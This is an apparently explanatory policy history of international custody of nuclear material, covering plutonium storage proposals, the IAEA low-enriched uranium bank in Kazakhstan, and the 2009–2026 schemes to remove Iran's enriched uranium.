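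Later accounts differ slightly in emphasis. Shea (1993), in *On the Application of IAEA Safeguards to Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium*, recalls disagreement about withdrawal and the location of the stores. The expert group that reported to the IAEA in 2005 concluded that this scheme and others of its time failed mainly because governments could not agree on the commitments and conditions that would entitle a state to take part. Both accounts are compatible with Berkhout's, because a rule for releasing plutonium also determines which states the custodian will trust with it.

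Choosing where to put the stores was difficult because the Statute barred the Agency from concentrating material in one country or region, while the staff study forecast that nearly all the plutonium would be in Western Europe. Spreading it out would have meant moving weapons material to countries that had none. American officials feared that there would be too many storage sites and that some would be in dangerous regions.

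Developing countries had reason to expect that a custodian with discretion would use it against them. The United States was considering long-term approvals for plutonium use in Europe and Japan only, and it had pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon reprocessing while Japan continued. It also wanted to keep military plutonium out of the scheme, so the countries with the most plutonium would have put only part of it under international control. Alternative B can therefore be read as a protection against unequal treatment as well as an attempt to weaken the rules. If the Agency must return every deposit on request, it cannot treat one state worse than another, even when that state is dangerous.

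The United States also objected to the idea of international plutonium storage itself. An early Carter directive had told officials to discourage it because it might make plutonium fuel respectable and so encourage its use. Congress then directed the president, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, to seek international storage arrangements. As a compromise, the PRC paper proposed that the United States join the talks and press for strict rules without promising to take part in the scheme.

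They were also protecting American vetoes. The United States would keep its legal right to refuse a use of plutonium from American fuel, but refusing would be politically harder if an international body had already approved the release, perhaps to a country such as Libya. If the United States stayed out, however, Britain and France might set up a weaker scheme without it.

The argument about respectability was strongest for countries that had not yet started reprocessing. It was weak in Europe, where the French and British plants were already under construction and the United States had no veto over the reprocessing of Euratom's own spent fuel. Supporters of storage could reply that there would be a plutonium surplus anyway. The journal article *International consensus sought on plutonium storage* makes this case, arguing that international control of the surplus would reduce the danger without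 hampering civil nuclear power.

By the time the group reported, the nuclear boom was fading. According to the IAEA's *Annual Report for 1982* (1983), 26 countries were planning 143 power plants, but most of these plans were not firm commitments. The Agency still forecast 720 to 950 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 2000, but the world had only 348 gigawatts in July 1997. With fewer reactors than expected using uranium, there was much less need for breeders, and fewer new countries took up reprocessing.

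The surplus still built up. The 150 tonnes that Berkhout estimated for the whole world in 1997 is close to the Americans' intermediate forecast for Europe and Japan in 2000, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. But the number of countries likely to hold plutonium had shrunk. Much of the stock was in Britain and France, which already had nuclear weapons, and other governments saw less urgency in putting it under international custody. The dispute over release had blocked agreement by 1982, and the slowdown probably explains why nobody tried hard to settle it afterwards.

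### The 1997 guidelines

Governments took up plutonium again in 1992. Japan worried that its growing civil stock would make other countries suspicious, so it sponsored talks in Vienna with Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. In 1997 the nine governments agreed on guidelines for managing plutonium, and the IAEA published them the following year as INFCIRC/549.

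Under the guidelines, each government states its policy and publishes annual figures for its civil plutonium, including an estimate of what remains in spent fuel. The figures include military plutonium once a government declares it no longer needed for defence. Governments also commit to avoiding an undue increase in the number of storage sites. The guidelines do not create an international store or give the Agency power over the release of plutonium.

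One part of the old statement of use survived in the export rules. Plutonium may leave a country only when the exporting and receiving governments "understand, and are satisfied with the intended end-use, the amounts involved ...". The two governments make this judgement between themselves, and a government using its own plutonium at home does not have to satisfy anyone else.

The United States proposed that governments also report their highly enriched uranium, but Russia and the Europeans objected that it was a valuable commodity and that the figures were commercially confidential. It also proposed a timetable for reducing civil plutonium stocks, which the others rejected because they expected their stocks to keep growing. The guidelines ask governments to consider the balance between supply and demand when they plan, but they are voluntary, set no limit, and don't define what counts as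 excess. China stopped publishing its figures after the declaration for 2016.

### Surplus weapons plutonium

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia dismantled thousands of warheads, which created another surplus. In September 1993 the United States offered to place material it no longer needed for weapons under IAEA safeguards, as the National Academies noted. That year Shea, then on the Agency's staff, suggested that states might now find it easier to agree on an international store, and that a state might even ask for one on its own territory.

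Shea also explained why ordinary safeguards would not be enough. Russia could offer facilities for inspection under its existing agreement, but the terms on which it could withdraw material did not suit disarmament. The significant quantity had little relevance because it is based on what a state needs to make its first bomb, and Russia and the United States already had thousands of bombs. Shea proposed that inspectors of a sealed store should aim to detect the removal of any single container. The cost would depend mainly on the number of stores and hardly at all on how much they held.

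In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began what became known as the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted inspectors to verify plutonium that was still in the form of weapons parts, whose shape and composition were secret. Normal measurements would have revealed secret information, so the three parties developed equipment that measured the radiation from a closed container behind an "information barrier". The barrier hid the data and showed the inspector only whether the container held more than an agreed minimum amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

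Inspectors could then seal the container and monitor the store. The states would keep title and possession, so the Agency would not have custody in the strict sense. But the states would promise never to use the material in weapons again. This made the scheme stricter than IPS in one respect, since IPS was designed to give plutonium back. The Agency would only have to confirm that the plutonium had not gone back to the military, without judging a future use.

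By 2002 the parties had working prototypes and a model legal agreement, and they ended the project that September. Neither government signed an agreement based on the model. The technical work had shown that inspectors could confirm something useful about a secret object without seeing it. But the governments had not decided which material they would submit or who would pay, and by then neither was pushing to settle these questions.

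### Civil stocks today

*Confronting the Paradox in Plutonium Policies*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that the United States and Russia had by then declared about 100 tonnes of weapons plutonium surplus and committed to putting it into a safer form, but that no similar policy covered civil stocks, which were over 50% larger.

Those stocks have roughly doubled since 1997. Governments' declarations in the 2020s indicate a world total of more than 300 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, or over 37,000 significant quantities. Britain has the largest stock, about 140 tonnes, including about 24 tonnes owned by foreign customers. France and Russia hold most of the rest.

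Japan owned about 44 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, with roughly four-fifths of it in Britain and France. This storage abroad is the closest thing in practice to what the Expert Group had in mind, since Japan owns the plutonium, another state holds it, and it usually comes home only as finished fuel for a particular reactor. Japan's power companies publish plans for using their plutonium, and since 2018 the government's policy has been to reduce the stock. But the arrangement rests on commercial contracts and agreements between governments, and the IAEA has no say in when the plutonium is released.

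In January 2025 the British government decided to immobilise its own plutonium at the Sellafield nuclear site and eventually bury it, rather than turn it into fuel. The process will take decades.

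## The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan: funding, rules of withdrawal and record

The IAEA's fuel bank is a stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) in eastern Kazakhstan. The Agency owns it and will sell from it to a state that has lost its supply of reactor fuel and cannot buy any elsewhere. The bank is a small part of what Eisenhower proposed in 1953, but its backers had a different aim, which was to weaken the case for national enrichment. A government that wants centrifuges can argue that foreign suppliers might one day stop deliveries for political reasons, and that argument is harder to make if an international body guarantees the fuel.

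Such a guarantee is called an assurance of supply. States have some reason to fear a cutoff, since Canada stopped uranium shipments to Western Europe and Japan for about a year in 1977 to obtain stricter safeguards terms. But earlier attempts to provide an assurance had failed. The IAEA staff paper *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (June 2004) describes a 1970s proposal for an international authority that would guarantee fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. The proposal failed partly because uranium was plentiful and partly because states would not give up the technologies. An IAEA committee on assurances of supply met 21 times between 1980 and 1987 without reaching a consensus.

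### The 2005 report and the conditional 50 million dollars

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Agency's Director General, reopened the subject in a speech to its members in September 2003 and refined his proposals in a magazine article that October. He suggested that governments restrict enrichment and reprocessing to plants under multinational control and guarantee fuel to countries without such plants. In June 2004 he appointed an international group of experts, who reported in February 2005.

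The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), conceded that the market already provided most of the security of supply that countries needed. Over two years, one Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. The group thought some countries might still want more certainty, and described three ways to provide it. Enrichment companies could promise to keep capacity in reserve, governments could jointly guarantee access to that capacity, or the IAEA could act as guarantor. If the IAEA took that role, the group expected it to arrange deliveries from supplier countries and thought it less likely to own the uranium itself.

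The group also expected that a state receiving a guarantee would probably have to give up its own enrichment and reprocessing, at least while the supply contract lasted, and accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. Participation would be voluntary. The group pointed out that a binding ban on national plants would change the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The bank that the IAEA eventually set up differs from what the group expected, because the IAEA owns the uranium and recipients do not have to give up anything.

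About a dozen proposals followed within a few years. Most were never carried out, including a German plan for a new enrichment plant under IAEA supervision. The fuel bank had the advantage of an early cash offer. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered the Agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, provided that other donors gave $100 million and the Agency's Board of Governors approved the bank. NTI set a two-year deadline, then extended it three times by a year each.

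Rauf (2015), who coordinated the Agency's work on fuel assurances until 2012, lists the matching pledges: $49.5 million from the United States, 25 million euros from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 completed the sum, and Kazakhstan contributed later. The Agency's regular budget pays nothing towards the bank, so members who disliked the idea could not object that it took money from other work.

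In 2010 the Agency's staff estimated that $150 million would buy and deliver 60 to 80 tonnes of LEU. The Agency eventually bought 90 tonnes, and Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the donations should also cover running costs until 2036. The money probably went further because uranium and enrichment were much cheaper by 2018, when the Agency signed the contracts. Nobody outside the Agency can check this, because it keeps the price secret. World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank* reports that it does so to avoid affecting the uranium market.

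### The objection to conditional supply

Several developing countries saw the proposals as an attempt to take away a right they already had. In a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Argentina (2005) welcomed the expert report as a useful contribution, but described the treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology as part of a general right to technological development. It argued that states lose that right only where they agree to give it up, and that in the treaty they had given up only weapons. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) reports that other critics suspected the suppliers of forming a cartel, and thought the scheme would add a second kind of discrimination to a treaty that already let five states keep nuclear weapons.

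Some Agency members objected to calling enrichment "sensitive". The staff replied that the Board had used the word in its rules on technical assistance.

In June 2009 the Board considered two proposals, NTI's bank and a similar reserve that Russia offered to keep at Angarsk in Siberia, and approved neither. Russia then asked for a vote on its own plan. The Board usually decides by consensus, but on 27 November 2009 it approved the Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. They feared that the plan would weaken their rights under Article IV, although the resolution stated that those rights were unaffected.

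The staff wrote a stronger guarantee into the proposal for the NTI bank. Receiving LEU "shall not require giving up the right" to set up or develop a national fuel cycle, and members remained free to expand their own production. The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions and Pakistan absent.

The country-by-country record in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* suggests that the concession did not win over the critics, though it probably made it easier for them to abstain. None of the eight opponents of 2009 voted in favour in 2010. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan stayed away, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. Ecuador and Tunisia, which had joined it, also abstained. Only India and Kenya changed to support, having abstained the year before. Intensive American lobbying and the change in membership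 also helped the plan pass, and some governments had opposed the earlier Russian plan partly because they felt rushed.

It also removed the exchange at the centre of the 2005 report. A state can now buy LEU from the bank for its power station while building an enrichment plant next door. Supporters could perhaps have won a majority for a stricter rule, since they had 23 votes in 2009. But that rule would have excluded the states that refused the condition, which were the ones it was meant to influence.

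Iran's position showed the limits of this compromise. Iran said it had to enrich its own uranium because no one would guarantee it fuel. But the bank's rules bar sales to any state in dispute with the IAEA over safeguards, which excluded Iran. The Iran Times reported that the Iranian foreign minister would accept the bank if it had a branch in Iran.

### Ownership, guarding and transport

When the Board voted, Kazakhstan was the only country that had shown interest in hosting the bank. It mines more uranium than any other country and has no enrichment plant. The bank is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, from which an American team removed about 600 kg of Soviet HEU in 1994. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* mentions reports in 2013 that earthquake risk and local opposition had ruled Ulba out.

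The IAEA and Kazakhstan took nearly three and a half years to negotiate the host agreement, a delay Rauf blames on both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's demands. They signed it on 27 August 2015, and it came into force in January 2017. The IAEA's head and Kazakhstan's president opened the storage building in August 2017, but the first uranium arrived only in October 2019, almost five years after the bank was originally supposed to be working.

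The agreement, in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), divides the work in detail. The table shows this division along with the transport arrangements.

| Right or duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Title to the uranium and its cylinders | IAEA |
| Decision to release uranium | IAEA Director General |
| Guards, safety and emergency response | Kazakhstan's authorities |
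| Handling and storage | Ulba plant, under contract to the IAEA |
| Safeguards inspection | IAEA |
| Cost of uranium, equipment and shipping to the store | IAEA, from donations |
| Cost of storage, electricity, heating and local staff | Kazakhstan, which charges the IAEA one euro a year |
| Passage to and from the store | Russia and China, under transit agreements |

Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the Agency's uranium, and its courts cannot seize it. Otherwise Kazakh law applies at the site. Anyone entering the store needs the Director General's consent, except Kazakh regulators, plant staff doing their contracted work and people responding to an emergency. The plant must record and report these visits. The Agency may fit its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.

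The Agency owns the uranium and has the legal power to release it, but the guards work for Kazakhstan. If Kazakhstan seriously broke the agreement, the Agency could end it with a year's notice, and Kazakhstan would have to pay for moving the bank elsewhere. Three arbitrators would settle any dispute. These remedies would work in a quarrel over costs or access, but they would not stop a government that had decided to keep the uranium.

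A state with centrifuges could enrich the bank's uranium further for use in weapons. If all 90 tonnes were enriched to 4.95%, the maximum the agreement allows, they would contain about 59 significant quantities of LEU. At 19.3 kg of reactor fuel per kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, they would yield more than 4.6 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, so it would first have to build one or send the material abroad. Its selection as host therefore provides more protection than the rules on access do.

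Kazakhstan is landlocked, which makes transport harder. The usual route to the sea is a railway of several thousand kilometres across Russia to St Petersburg. In June 2015 the Agency signed an agreement under which Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, must let the uranium through promptly and without taxes or interference. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* reports a later transport contract with Tenex, a Rosatom company. The Agency also made an agreement with China, which gives it a second route if Russia is a party to the dispute that has interrupted a country's fuel supply.

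The first delivery, 32 cylinders from the French company Orano, tested part of the Russian route. The cylinders travelled by truck, ship and train for more than four weeks and reached Ulba on 17 October 2019. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered the other 28 on 10 December, containing uranium mined in Kazakhstan and enriched at a Russian plant.

### Withdrawing uranium

Suppose country A has one 1,000 MWe reactor and buys all its enriched uranium from a supplier in country B. The two governments quarrel over something unrelated to nuclear weapons, and B stops deliveries. A's reactor can keep running until its next refuelling, which might be a year or more away.

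The bank is a last resort, so A must first try to buy uranium from other companies or through other governments. If it fails, it can send a request to the IAEA. The IAEA's published rules contain five criteria:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
2. The state cannot obtain LEU on the market, from another government or in any other way.
3. The Agency's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in the state.
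4. The Board is not considering any issue about safeguards in the state.
5. The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covering all its peaceful nuclear activities.

The Director General decides whether A meets them. The Board approved the criteria and a model supply agreement in advance, so it does not vote on each request, and the Director General only has to keep it informed. A therefore does not need to win a majority among the Board's 35 governments, some of which may be friendly with B. The Board still has some influence, because the fourth criterion excludes A if the Board has a safeguards issue about A on its agenda.

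Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, criticised the draft criteria in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*. They required the Director General to establish that a disruption had no technical or commercial cause, and he doubted that the Director General could do this. The Agency does not see fuel contracts, and a supplier with political motives can always claim that the customer paid late. Such contracts usually leave disputes to arbitrators, who may take months or years. The published criteria refer only to exceptional circumstances affecting the availability or transfer of fuel. The Director General therefore does not have to rule on who broke the contract, but must still be satisfied that the requesting state could not buy uranium elsewhere.

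Goldschmidt also thought the safeguards test was too weak, because a finding that nobody has diverted declared material does not cover material the state never declared. He wanted the Agency to confirm that it had no sign of undeclared activities, and preferably to require the Additional Protocol. The Board adopted neither change, though it did tighten the draft by requiring a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a condition that excludes India, Pakistan and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. A state with undeclared material or activities can therefore still qualify, provided the issue has not reached the Board.

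If A qualifies, it signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of replacing the uranium before any leaves the store. This may be more than the Agency originally paid. In 2010 the IAEA valued the 120 tonnes at Angarsk at about $250 million, so 20 tonnes would have cost around $42 million. At mid-2020s prices A would have to pay considerably more. The bank offers no discount or credit, which could be a serious obstacle for a poor country already in a crisis.

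Ulba then prepares the cylinders for transport. Under the arrangements Rauf describes, A becomes the owner at the plant and is liable for accidents from then on. The Agency has little money to pay damages and did not want to own the uranium while it was being moved by train.

The supply agreement limits what A can do next:

- A may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant that lost its supply.
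- A may not enrich it further, reprocess it or send it to another country unless the Agency agrees.
- The same controls apply to plutonium that forms in the fuel.
- A must accept safeguards and follow the Agency's standards on safety and physical protection.
- The Agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council.

Rauf considers these terms stricter than any country's export controls. They allow the bank to prevent states from enriching its uranium even though it doesn't require them to renounce enrichment. Once the fuel is in A, however, the Agency has only safeguards and the threat of a report, as it would with fuel from any other supplier.

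The Agency also had to be able to release the uranium without anyone else's consent. Supplier states often attach conditions, which the industry calls flags, to the nuclear material they sell. A supplier that kept the right to approve later transfers could have blocked the bank's deliveries. Some supplier states asked for this right, but the Agency's staff refused and insisted on buying only uranium free of conditions that would defeat the bank's purpose.

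Finally, the Agency uses A's payment to buy replacement uranium. The original purchase took at least nine months from contract to delivery. If another state lost its supply before the replacement arrived, it could draw only on the uranium left in the bank.

### How long 90 tonnes would last

The IAEA describes the bank as 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound in which enrichment plants handle uranium, but 90 tonnes is almost certainly the weight of the uranium alone. The same IAEA page describes the bank's 60 cylinders as full. A standard cylinder of this type can hold 2.28 tonnes of hexafluoride, so 60 full ones hold about 137 tonnes. Uranium makes up about 68% of that weight, or 92 tonnes. If the 90 tonnes were hexafluoride, they would contain only 61 tonnes of uranium.

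According to Jawerth, this is enough for one complete core of a 1,000 MWe reactor or for three reloads, each of which replaces part of the core. Three reloads keep A's reactor running for three years if it refuels every 12 months, or for four and a half years if it refuels every 18 months. The 18-month figure agrees with the estimate of 20 tonnes a year for a large reactor. In either case A has time to settle the quarrel or find a new supplier, but not to build an enrichment industry from nothing. It would also have less reason to start building one.

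A country about to open its first reactor would be in a weaker position, because filling the empty core would use up the whole bank. The bank also could not help a country with many reactors for long, because it holds three reloads. The market supplies more than 380 each year.

A also needs a factory to turn the bank's hexafluoride into pellets and then into fuel assemblies that fit A's reactor. If B made the assemblies as well as the enriched uranium, the bank would replace only part of what A had lost. Ukraine began testing American-made assemblies in its larger Soviet-designed reactors in 2005, and first loaded them into a smaller type of reactor only in 2023.

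### The Russian and American reserves

Two other stocks serve the same purpose. Russia set up its reserve at Angarsk in 2010. The site also hosts an enrichment company in which other countries can buy shares without receiving the technology. The American Assured Fuel Supply took effect in August 2011. The US Department of Energy created it by diluting surplus HEU from the weapons programme.

| | IAEA bank | Angarsk reserve | American Assured Fuel Supply |
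|---|---|---|---|
| Title while in store | IAEA | Russia | United States |
| Size at the start | 90 tonnes | About 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes |
| Place | Kazakhstan | Russia | United States |
| Who decides on release | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General, who then asks Russia to deliver | US government |
| Who can receive it | IAEA members with comprehensive safeguards | Non-nuclear-weapon states with comprehensive safeguards | American customers, and foreign customers that meet American export rules |

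Russia pays to store and safeguard the Angarsk uranium. The buyer pays the market price in advance, and Russia delivers the uranium to St Petersburg, where it becomes the Agency's property and then immediately the buyer's. The Board does not vote on individual requests here either. Russia changed its laws so it could promise the export licences ahead of time. The Agency therefore decides on each request but depends on Russia to carry out the decision.

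For a country that fears an American embargo, the Angarsk reserve may be good insurance and the American reserve is worth little, while the reverse holds for a country that fears Russia. The IAEA bank is smaller than either, but it is the only one of the three that does not belong to a supplier state. Britain offers a fourth assurance that involves no stock, a government promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts as long as the customer meets the agreed conditions.

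### The record so far

As far as is publicly known, no state had drawn on the IAEA bank by October 2026. In The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the Ulba plant reported that nobody had requested the reserve since it opened. A withdrawal since then would have been hard to hide, because the Director General must inform the Board and the cylinders must cross several borders. Kazakhstan still promotes the bank, and in September its delegate cited it as a contribution to the security of fuel supplies (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference*). The host agreement's first ten years end in January 2027, and it renews automatically unless one side gave notice a year earlier.

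Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted the uranium trade. European power companies looked for alternatives to Russian fuel, and in 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with temporary waivers. Russia then restricted its exports to the United States. None of this led to a request to the bank. The United States isn't eligible, and European operators of Soviet-designed reactors mainly needed fuel assemblies, which the bank does not stock. Other companies also had uranium and enrichment services to sell, although at higher prices.

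It is harder to know whether the bank has discouraged enrichment, because governments seldom announce that they have decided not to build a plant. No government has publicly given up enrichment because of the bank. The United Arab Emirates, one of the donors, renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, before the Board approved the bank. South Korea co-sponsored the Board's resolution but kept seeking its own enrichment, and obtained American support for this in 2025. In January 2025, Saudi Arabia's energy minister announced that his country would enrich uranium and sell it.

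Supporters can fairly answer that the bank is insurance, which can be worth having even if nobody claims on it. The staff described it from the start as "designed to be used rarely". It might even deter suppliers from stopping deliveries, since they gain less by doing so if the customer can get three years' fuel from Kazakhstan. The bank also cost little compared with a single large reactor, which costs billions. It cost $150 million, and the reserve is expected to last until 2036. Some governments that voted for the bank wanted only the insurance, whatever the United States hoped to achieve with it.

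The other view is that there was little demand for the bank. The market was already reliable for states in good standing, as the expert group had found in 2005. The states with the most reason to fear a cut-off were those in dispute over safeguards, and the rules exclude them. A government that wants enrichment may also want the technology, the prestige, a share of the fuel business or the option of a weapon, and an assurance of supply provides none of these. Countries with large nuclear industries, such as South Korea, need far more fuel than the bank holds.

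The record supports this second view more strongly on enrichment. The bank can protect a country with one or two reactors from a rare kind of political pressure, and seven years without a claim don't show that it has failed. But the countries it protects best are also those whose enrichment plans least worried its supporters. A government with only one or two reactors was unlikely to build an enrichment plant anyway, since buying fuel abroad costs much less.

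## Sending one country's uranium abroad: Iran from 2009 to 2026

The fuel bank's rules exclude Iran because of its safeguards dispute with the IAEA. Other governments have instead tried to move Iran's enriched uranium abroad. They discussed four arrangements between 2009 and 2026, but only the December 2015 arrangement led to a shipment. Unlike the earlier schemes, these concerned one country's existing stock. Iran negotiated under sanctions and, by 2026, after two rounds of bombing.

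| | October 2009 | May 2010 | December 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1,200 kg of LEU | 1,200 kg of LEU | About 11 tonnes of LEU | Up to 440.9 kg of HEU |
| Destination | Russia, then France | Turkey | Russia | Kazakhstan |
| Title | Not specified in the published outline | Iran kept it | Iran sold the uranium | Not settled |
| What Iran would get | Fuel for a research reactor, about a year later | The same fuel, within a year | Natural uranium and relief from sanctions | Whatever a wider deal with the United States gave it |
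| What would bring the uranium back | Nothing, though Iran would receive finished fuel | A request from Iran, if the others broke the terms | Nothing | Not settled |
| Outcome | Iran withdrew its initial agreement | The United States and its partners did not accept | Shipment completed | No agreement |

### The removal from Ulba in 1994

The Ulba plant in Kazakhstan, which now houses the fuel bank, was the site of an earlier and easier removal. In 1993 the plant's director offered an American diplomat HEU left over from a Soviet submarine programme that had ended in 1981 (Khodjayev 2026, *Will US take up Kazakhstan's offer to host Iran's uranium stockpile?*). The Americans found it stored behind an old padlock. In October 1994, 31 American specialists arrived in secret and spent nearly a month packing 581 kg into 448 barrels, which they flew to the United States. The Times of Central Asia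 reports that the uranium was enriched to 90%, which would make it about 21 significant quantities.

Kazakhstan received compensation and never asked for the uranium back. It had no use for the material, no enrichment plant, and no dispute with the United States in which it could use the uranium as leverage. Negotiators with Iran had none of these advantages. Workers at the Ulba plant also found crates of beryllium, a metal that can be used in nuclear weapons, addressed to Tehran but never shipped.

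### The fuel swap of October 2009

In 2009 Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The reactor runs on uranium enriched to just under 20%, but Iran was enriching only to about 3.5%. The United States, France and Russia saw a chance to reduce Iran's stock, and in October ElBaradei, who still headed the IAEA, proposed a draft agreement to all four governments. Under the draft, Iran would send 1,200 kg of LEU to Russia in one batch before the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further and France would make it into fuel containing about 120 kg of uranium, which would reach Iran about a year after the agreement.

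Iran had about 1,800 kg of LEU at the time, so the swap would have removed two-thirds of it and left too little for a bomb. Iran would have given up the uranium at the start and then depended on Russia and France for the following year. It had reason to worry, since it had bought into a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and never received any uranium from it.

Iranian negotiators accepted the idea in principle, but politicians of several factions attacked it at home. Iran then proposed a simultaneous exchange on its own soil, beginning with 400 kg. This would have protected Iran, but all the LEU would have stayed in the country for the year or so needed to make the fuel. ElBaradei suggested that Turkey hold the uranium in the meantime, under IAEA custody. Iran did not accept the suggestion that winter, and in February 2010 it began enriching uranium to nearly 20% itself.

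### The Tehran Declaration of May 2010

Brazil and Turkey revived the idea of storing the uranium in Turkey and signed a declaration with Iran on 17 May 2010. Iran would deposit 1,200 kg there within a month of a final agreement. The uranium would remain Iran's property, and Iran and the IAEA could station observers at the site. The United States, France, Russia and the IAEA would have a year to deliver the fuel. If they did not keep to the terms, Turkey would return the uranium promptly and unconditionally when Iran asked.

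These are the most complete custody terms in the Iranian case, and they largely addressed Iran's fear of losing both uranium and fuel. But they did not specify who would decide whether the other parties had broken them. If Iran could decide this alone, Turkey would have been close to a storage contractor, obliged to return the uranium whenever Iran claimed a breach.

President Obama had told Brazil's president in an April letter that holding the uranium in Turkey was a possible compromise, but his government turned the declaration down. The amount to be sent abroad had stayed at 1,200 kg for seven months while Iran kept enriching. Iran's stock had grown to about 2,400 kg, so the shipment would now remove only half of it, and Iran intended to go on enriching to nearly 20%. On 9 June the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions on Iran, with Brazil and Turkey voting against, and no uranium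 was shipped.

The American objection about quantity was sound, but it may not have justified refusing, because refusal left all 2,400 kg in Iran, and Iran was soon making its own reactor fuel.

### The shipment of December 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the European Union. For 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%. It had to dilute anything over 300 kg or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. It could continue enriching at one plant, using 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for the first ten years.

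On 28 December 2015 a ship left for Russia with about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, including the uranium enriched to near 20% that Iran had not already made into fuel. Iran received natural uranium in exchange, including 60 tonnes from Kazakhstan, according to The Times of Central Asia. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had carried out its first commitments, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day.

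The natural uranium Iran received replaced the ore it had used, but not the enrichment work. Producing each kilogram at 3.5% takes 7.8 kg of natural uranium and 4.3 SWU, by the separative work formula with tails of 0.3%. Iran's remaining centrifuges each did less than 1 SWU a year, so together they could make at most about 1.2 tonnes of 3.5% uranium a year. Replacing the shipment would have taken them at least six years, even if the 11 tonnes was the weight of the hexafluoride rather than the uranium alone. No guard or return clause was needed, because the uranium now belonged to a buyer and Iran could rebuild its stockpile only by repeating the enrichment.

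The deal's weakness was that Iran still knew how to build better centrifuges. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, installed faster machines, and started enriching to 60% in April 2021. The shipment of uranium to Russia had delayed Iran's nuclear program by several years, and Iran never got that uranium back.

### Kazakhstan's offer and the June memorandum

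The stock in dispute in 2026 weighs less than the one in 2015 but is much closer to weapons use. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That stock contains 264.5 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), which is 10.6 times the 25 kg significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, or roughly ten bombs' worth. Enriching it to 60% took about 98% of the separative work needed to reach 90%.

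A second American and Israeli campaign began in February 2026. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reports that during the negotiations that followed, IAEA head Rafael Grossi met Kazakhstan's president in Astana and then told the Financial Times that Kazakhstan would take Iran's uranium if the two sides reached a deal. The Kazakh foreign ministry was more guarded, saying on 1 June that several countries were ready to give technical assistance, provided all the parties first reached the necessary international agreements.

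Nobody published terms for ownership of the uranium or its release. The Kazakh policy adviser Miras Zhiyenbayev, whose article Khodjayev summarises, proposed an escrow supervised by the IAEA, in which a third party holds an asset until both sides meet agreed conditions. He thought Iran could accept Kazakhstan as custodian without appearing to surrender to the United States.

Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group doubted this. In RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*, he argued that Iran would want a custodian it could trust to send the uranium back if the United States broke its word, and that only Russia and China qualified. President Trump had ruled out both on 27 May, and Iran refused to send anything to the United States. Vaez's objection concerns the purpose of the escrow, which depends on whether Kazakhstan would return the uranium if the deal collapsed.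 If it would, Iran would regain enough for ten bombs at the most dangerous moment; otherwise, Iran would be giving the material up for good and would want more in return.

The United States and Iran then chose a method that avoided the question. Their memorandum of 17 June left the details to later talks but set "down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision as the minimum (quoted in DeCamp 2026, *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*). Down-blending dilutes the uranium with less enriched uranium.

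If Iran diluted the whole 440.9 kg with natural uranium to 3.67%, the old limit, it would have about 8.8 tonnes. Making a kilogram at 90% takes about 4.5 SWU from the original stock and about 69 from the diluted uranium, so the same centrifuges would need some 15 times as long. The delay is useful, but dilution leaves all the uranium-235 in Iran, and 8.8 tonnes is far more than the 2015 deal allowed. Without limits on centrifuges, dilution would protect other countries much less than shipping the uranium abroad.

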